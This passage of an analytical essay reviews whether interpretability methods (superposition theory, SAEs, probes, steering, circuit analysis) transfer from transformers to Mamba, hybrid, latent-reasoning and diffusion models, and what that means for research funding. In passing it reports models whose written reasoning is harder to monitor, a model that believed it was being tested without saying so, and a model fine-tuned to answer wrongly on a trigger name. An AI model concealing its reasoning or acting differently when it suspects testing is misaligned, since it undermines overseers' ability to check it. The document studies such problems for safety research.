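The first claim depends on what interpretability is compared with. Suppose the alternative is another kind of research worth 0.8 a year that faces the same risk. Over ten years it is worth 5.2 and the interpretability work 6.5, so the risk lowers both values but leaves their order unchanged. Suppose instead that the alternative is worth only 0.6 a year but keeps its value through any change of architecture. Over ten years it is worth 6, still slightly less than the interpretability work. If the yearly chance of change is 20%, however, the interpretability work is worth only 4.5 over ten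 years, less than the alternative. Over three years at the same 20% chance, it is still worth more than the alternative, 2.4 compared with 1.8.

The risk of architecture change is therefore a reason to move money only to research that would carry over better to new architectures. This reason is much stronger for people who expect AGI to take a long time.

### Gao's case for deeper understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied on 5 December 2025 with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which Gao described as a personal opinion and not necessarily the team's. Gao thinks that AGI "will likely look very different from current models" and concludes that researchers should seek knowledge that applies beyond those models. Nanda's team had treated the possibility of fundamentally different AI as an objection to answer, but Gao gives it as one of the two main reasons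 to aim for full understanding. The other is that full understanding makes it easier to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming.

Gao compares using alignment methods that people do not understand to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The fix may fail at any time, and nobody will know why. Someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. For example, if the kind of steering used on Sonnet 4.5 left a very different model's misalignment rate at 0%, researchers would need to know whether the model was well behaved or the steering had failed.

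Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence that ambitious work is progressing. In 2022, researchers traced a simple behaviour in a language model to more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. They also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing all activity outside the circuit with its average over all the training data. People can often fully understand these circuits in a day.

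These circuits come from new models that the researchers trained with very few connections, and Gao accepts that the approach cannot itself scale to the most advanced models. The researchers hope to produce a fully interpretable GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018) and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding the field can devise.

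This progress makes full understanding of a small transformer more plausible, but doesn't show that the understanding would apply to anything else. An account of particular attention channels is among the findings most closely tied to attention, so it is less likely to last than the tests, since researchers can replace the activity outside a supposed circuit in any network whose parts they can separate. Gao's claim that deeper knowledge lasts longer is plausible, but the post supports it with an analogy, not a case in which such knowledge survived a change of architecture.

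The first commenter on the post argued that full human understanding of AI systems is unattainable, because they contain too much detail for one person to hold and because even answering a single question reliably requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. Yet the commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and thought many of them were "more future-proof", meaning more likely to apply to very different AI systems. The commenter thus accepted part of the argument from architecture change despite criticizing Gao's goal, but did not say which projects would last or why.

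Other replies to the pragmatic turn did not base their arguments on architecture. David Bau responded with the essay *In Defense of Curiosity*, and Jacob Steinhardt also joined the discussion. Hendrycks, in a comment, thanked Nanda for changing course publicly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He blamed the AI safety community's "genius worship", naming Olah as the example. He linked to the 2022 post that contains his remark about Vision Transformers but did not repeat the remark.

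### Priorities in 2026

Anthropic's team moved in the same direction as DeepMind's during 2026. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically focused on a long-term plan to understand networks fully. It now concentrates more on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. At the illustrative risk of 10% a year, the chance of no architecture change within 18 months is about 85%, so the risk should have little effect on most of this work.

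One reason Lindsey gives is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models still write reasoning in words, so some of the loss people fear from vector-based reasoning has begun before any switch to it. As written reasoning shows less of what a model is doing, developers have more need for methods that read activations. A move to reasoning in vectors could therefore make some interpretability tools useless and others more valuable.

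Anthropic had already used one such method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. In the audit, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

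The basic method does not require identifying circuits, so researchers could probably adapt it to another kind of language model, though they would have to train new copies. But it gives a shallower understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an online critique of the pragmatic turn, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the system can describe thoughts the model never had. It also argues that judging interpretability by task scores will crowd out work aimed at understanding.

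Researchers outside the companies may not know what architecture the leading models use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) regretted in November that nobody outside the companies could tell whether Goodfire's methods for studying neurons apply to their unpublished designs. The writer expected at least some of the work to transfer directly, perhaps until fully recurrent networks replace looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times.

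## Whether features and superposition hold in other architectures: arguments and experiments, 2022 to 2026

Nanda's team recommended superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant across architectures. The standard demonstration of superposition supports this, since it uses a small network without attention. Researchers have to test whether language models of other designs behave like that network. Early experiments used Mamba, and those of 2026 also cover models that mix attention with recurrent layers and models that reason in vectors.

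### Why superposition does not need attention

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of features, *x*, into a vector with fewer dimensions and then recover the list. A matrix *W* maps the features down to the short vector *h* = *Wx*. The transpose of the same matrix maps *h* back up, the network adds a bias *b*, and a ReLU replaces any negative number with zero:

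$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With weights 1 and −1 and zero bias, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. In the paper's experiments an active feature can take any value between 0 and 1, but here, to simplify the arithmetic, each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0.

| Active features | Probability | *h* | Recovered features | Squared error |
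|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First only | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Second only | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | *p*² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Recovery fails only when both features are active, so the expected squared error is 2*p*², where *p* is the probability that each feature is active. Storing one feature perfectly and always guessing the other's average gives an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). If each feature is active 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with superposition and 0.0475 with only one feature stored. Superposition has the lower error whenever *p* is below one third.

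The ReLU is essential. Without it, the first feature on its own would be reconstructed as 1, −1, and the expected error would be 2*p*, or 0.1 in the same example, about twice the error from storing only one feature. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that a purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became rarer.

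The argument therefore assumes that features are rarely active, that there are more useful features than dimensions, and that a nonlinear operation reads them. A network can meet these conditions without attention, and Mamba plausibly does. But a new architecture could fail to meet one of them, for instance by having so many dimensions that features no longer have to share them. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would generalise to real networks.

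### Features in a transformer and in Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested whether two architectures learn the same features by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text. They trained a separate SAE on every layer of both models, each with 24,576 features for 768-dimensional activations. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it. For comparison, they repeated the matching with a second Pythia and with a second set of SAEs trained on the first Pythia.

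| What they compared | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Two Pythias with different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture reduced the match between features only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Individual neurons, however, hardly matched, which supports Wentworth's warning that neurons are not always the right thing to compare.

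The most closely matched features were mostly simple ones, such as those for punctuation marks and word endings, while more complex features typically correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature for deception would presumably be complex, so the average correlation is weak evidence that it would look the same in another architecture. Both models learned from the same text, so the experiment does not show what happens when developers change the data and the architecture together. Wang and colleagues also caution that SAEs capture only some of a model's features.

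The concept of a feature and the method of finding features with SAEs both carried over to Mamba. The SAEs already trained on other models could not be reused, so Wang and colleagues had to train 24 new ones, one for each of Mamba's layers.

### Probes, steering and edited facts

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several interpretability methods on Mamba and on RWKV, another recurrent architecture. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, where the model answered correctly, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A simple probe based on average activations scored 0.78 on Mamba, where 0.5 is chance, so Mamba's activations still carried information about the right answer when its output was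 wrong. The same kind of probe scored 0.75 on a comparable transformer.

Steering vectors also worked, though somewhat less well. At the smaller of two model sizes, they changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and had almost no effect on sycophancy in either. Paulo and colleagues could also steer the recurrent models by changing their fixed-size state, which transformers lack. They place their methods within representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer, so the study provides some of the evidence about other architectures that Zou and colleagues' work on transformers could not. The methods carried over almost unchanged, although each probe and steering vector had to come from the new model's own activations.

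Casper's prediction that causal tracing and rank-one editing would have close analogues held in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, which compares Mamba-2.8b with a Pythia of the same size. When the researchers traced 400 facts, the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name mattered most for recall, much as in GPT-2 XL. The finding about MLPs did not hold in Mamba, since no part of the model had a strong effect only at the subject. The researchers therefore tried ROME on three matrices in each layer, and it worked best on the one that produces the layer's output.

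They also tested whether a single linear map could turn the model's representation of a subject into the answer to a question about it, such as which sport an athlete plays. Such a map gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, so linear structure was similarly common in the two architectures, though incomplete in both.

In a transformer, researchers can block the attention link between two words and see whether the answer gets worse, but this method transferred only in part to Mamba. Mamba mixes each word with its neighbours and passes the result through a nonlinear function before adding it to the state, which makes it hard to remove one word's contribution to one later word. The researchers could only block what a word passed on to all later words, so they could not isolate the role of the last word in the prompt, which earlier work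 had done in GPT models.

They suggest that facts are localised at the end of the subject's name because language models process text from left to right, and the end of the name is the first point at which recognising the subject is possible and useful. If they are right, this finding should hold in any architecture that processes text in order.

### Circuits and the induction-head example

Circuits are a harder test because they depend on particular parts of a network. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a task for which researchers had already mapped a circuit in GPT-2 Small. The prompt introduces Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then has Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone. The model should answer "Lucas".

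Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that layer 39 was a bottleneck in a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. For each name, they averaged the vectors that reach the layer's state. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model switched to the new name more than 95% of the time. They had to extend an automatic circuit-finding tool to distinguish between positions in the text, and they mapped only part of the circuit, leaving much of what happens before and after layer 39 unexplained. They could not reuse the earlier map of attention heads because Mamba has none.

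They also found that they could remove about half of Mamba's layers with little effect on accuracy at this task, as they could in GPT-2 Small. Hendrycks and Hiscott had cited this kind of robustness as a reason to study models from the top down. It appears in Mamba too, whose layers, like those of GPT-2 Small, add their outputs to a running total.

Wang and colleagues studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Lauren Okafor" occurs once and "Lauren" occurs again, the model predicts "Okafor". In a transformer, this prediction comes mostly from two attention heads. One adds information about the previous word to each word. The other, the induction head, uses that information to find what followed "Lauren" last time. Mamba instead uses a convolution, which combines each word with the few before it, to merge "Lauren" and "Okafor". Layer 17 then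 stores the pair in its state until "Lauren" appears again.

Wang and colleagues conclude that different parts implement the same algorithm. Mamba also stores the pair one token late. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw the same delay with names, and neither team could explain it.

Potts partly credits the discovery of induction heads for two state-space models, H3 and BASED. Designers learned from it that language models need the ability that induction heads provide. They could test any architecture for this ability, even though they could not copy attention heads into a network without attention. This is the clearest example of a finding about transformers that kept its value in another architecture, though the benefit was a more capable model, not a safer one.

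The example also makes Mamba's induction circuit weaker evidence that different architectures converge on the same algorithm. Mamba grew out of the same line of research as H3, so its designers built on work already concerned with induction. An architecture with a more independent history would be a better test.

### Hybrid models

By 2026 several developers had released hybrid models, which keep a few attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones. These include Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0, Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear, so open models have already moved partly away from the transformer. It is not publicly known whether the strongest closed models are hybrids.

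In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They found that a block of recurrent layers just before attention determines what to look up, and attention then performs the lookup, whereas earlier work had credited such lookups largely to attention. When they copied the block's output at the last token from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, Qwen3.5-9B gave the first prompt's answer in 99% of cases.

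Copying activations between runs therefore worked well on hybrids, but the existing account of retrieval needed an extra part because it included no equivalent of the block that sets the target. The finding also varied with model size. In Qwen3.5-27B, copying activations from any single block did not redirect the answer, and Zeng and colleagues had to copy them from several blocks together.

When they removed the block from the 9B model, it still answered every question correctly on the main version of the task, because later attention layers made up for the loss. Nanda's team had named this kind of compensation as one reason transformers are hard to reverse-engineer, and it persisted in the hybrid design.

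Zeng and colleagues then moved the block from Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 4.0-7B, replacing the two blocks that did the same job. The two models use different recurrent mechanisms, and their developers trained them independently. With linear maps translating between the models' activations, Granite answered 94% of questions correctly, compared with none when its two blocks were removed without a replacement. The reverse transplant worked poorly. Qwen answered 46% correctly, compared with 75% when intact and 35% without the block. These transplants are the closest the experiments came to reusing a circuit in another architecture, but the researchers first had to find the circuit in both models.

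*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested twelve models, some hybrids and some transformers, on two-step questions. For example, a model is told that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and it has to get from the ball to Alice and then from Alice to the garden. In every model, attention accounted for most of the effect in the second step. Its share was 95% in Nemotron-H, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention.

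Some hybrids could also look up a fact in the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer. Kale and colleagues changed the fact stored there, which multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Three of the seven hybrids they tested this way showed no such lookup, and neither architecture nor training predicted which ones did. Researchers who know a new hybrid's design therefore still have to run the experiment to learn how it retrieves facts.

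### Models that reason in vectors, and diffusion models

Nanda's team worried about future models that pass vectors from one step of reasoning to the next. Small models of this kind already exist. As *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains, Coconut feeds the network's final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. CODI trains a model to reason this way by matching some of its activations to those of a model that reasons in words. The largest model in the 2026 paper has 4 billion parameters. Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still reason in words.

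Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, applied both training methods to GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the model's own output matrix to translate each reasoning vector into its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, the model had to calculate how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The tokens for successive vectors included 30, 40 and 70, the same steps a person would write down.

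Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover the expected steps in up to 65–93% of correctly answered maths problems, depending on the model. They also devised a method that does not require knowing the solution in advance. It produced a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, where an overseer would need it more.

On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers skipped the vectors, so the vectors contained little reasoning to interpret. On maths, models that could reason in either vectors or words scored 3.5 to 29.3 percentage points higher in words. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that training becomes unstable in both methods as the number of vector steps grows. These weaknesses may help explain why developers have been slow to adopt the approach, and a version that overcame them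 might be less readable. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) found clear intermediate results in CODI's vectors on short calculations, but the pattern became partial or disappeared on harder ones.

Coconut and CODI change how a transformer runs but keep its attention, so they test the loss of written reasoning more than a change of architecture. Diffusion language models change the order in which a model writes words. They typically start with masked words and fill them in over several passes. *DLM-Scope* (2026) extends SAEs to these models, which is possible because an SAE needs only activations. Showing that the features are the same as in models that write in order would take a comparison like the one between Pythia and Mamba. If facts sit at the end of a subject's name because models read in order, as has been suggested, that explanation gives no reason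 to expect the same pattern in diffusion models.

### A general problem is not a general solution

If superposition occurs in every architecture, so does the interference it causes between features. In the two-feature example, the matrix *W*ᵀ*W* contains a weight of −1 from the first feature to the second. Someone reading the weights could conclude that the first feature suppresses the second, when the connection exists only because they share a dimension. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider this kind of interference a central issue in moving from explaining single answers to explaining the model more broadly.

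Researchers who understand superposition can avoid spending years looking for one feature per neuron in the next architecture. They would still need a way to separate the features, and SAEs do this incompletely even in transformers, where researchers have had the most practice. The lasting value of the concept therefore depends on finding a method that works wherever superposition occurs. If Cammarata is right that better architectures can make neurons easy to interpret, methods for undoing superposition might become unnecessary, which funders should welcome.

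Researchers might also be able to reuse some feature labels across architectures. If a Mamba feature responds to the same French passages as a Pythia feature, they could provisionally give it the same label. But the features that matched most closely between Pythia and Mamba were the simple ones, which are usually the easiest to label from scratch.
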